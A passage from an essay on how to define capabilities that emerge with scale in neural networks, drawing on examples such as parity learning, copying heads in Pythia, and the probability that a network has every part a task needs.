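The word "requires" is a problem for the definition because different mechanisms can produce the same capability. The sum and difference networks both compute exclusive-or, so exclusive-or requires neither network's mechanism. The same problem arises in networks trained on the artificial parity task. Baherwani and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines positions without attention, learned the task about ten times faster than a transformer. The task therefore doesn't require learning an attention pattern, although doing so is a bottleneck for transformers. Even the transformer learned smoothly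 when it was nudged towards the right positions, so the definition has to specify the training procedure as well as the architecture.

It also has to specify how finely we describe the mechanism. Baherwani and colleagues compared pairs of copying examples in Pythia models with 410 million parameters. They identified 16 important heads for each example, and on average only about 6 were the same for both. That is nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the heads differed, so copying doesn't require one fixed set. It may still require some head that attends to the token to be copied, so we should describe the mechanism by what its parts do.

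Whether a capability requires a particular mechanism can depend on how the task is described. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a rule about grammatical structure and a simpler rule about word order. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, following the structural rule scores 100% and following the word-order rule scores 0%. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Either rule is enough if the capability is defined as forming questions like those in training, but only the structural rule is enough if it also covers the sentences where the rules give different answers.

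The definition also goes wrong about abruptness. Suppose a capability requires ten separate parts, and a network of a given size has each part with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it has all ten is q^10, which rises from 0.001 to 0.35 to 0.90 as q goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99. The calculation is the same as for exact-match scoring, but here the steep rise is not an artefact of scoring, because a network with only nine of the parts can't do the task. The rise doesn't require any part to become common abruptly. If any one of ten alternative mechanisms would be enough, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)^10, which is already 0.65 when q is 0.1, so the capability tends to appear early. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar idea, due to Eric Michaud and others, that networks learn discrete units of skill and that larger networks are more likely to have every unit a task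 needs.

It seems better to base the definition on an experiment. For a stated model family, training procedure and continuous measure, we could call a capability mechanistically scale-emergent if performance jumps from one model to the next and giving the earlier model a stated kind of component produces most of the gain. Copying in Pythia qualifies, with attention patterns as the component. On Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence, GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't qualify, because it improved smoothly when measured by edit distance. Logical deduction in the larger Pythia model doesn't qualify either, on Billa's evidence, because accuracy rose slowly, from 0% at step 10,000 to 24% at step 50,000, and nobody has identified a component that would supply the rest.

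If several mechanisms could produce a capability, this test applies to the one the model acquired, so the same capability could be emergent in one model and not in another. A model that learned sums one at a time would gradually reach 9,000 correct answers out of 10,000, while a model that found a general method might reach that number in a single jump. The test also reverses Broad's use of "emergent", because a capability counts as emergent only if we can explain the gain by a component.
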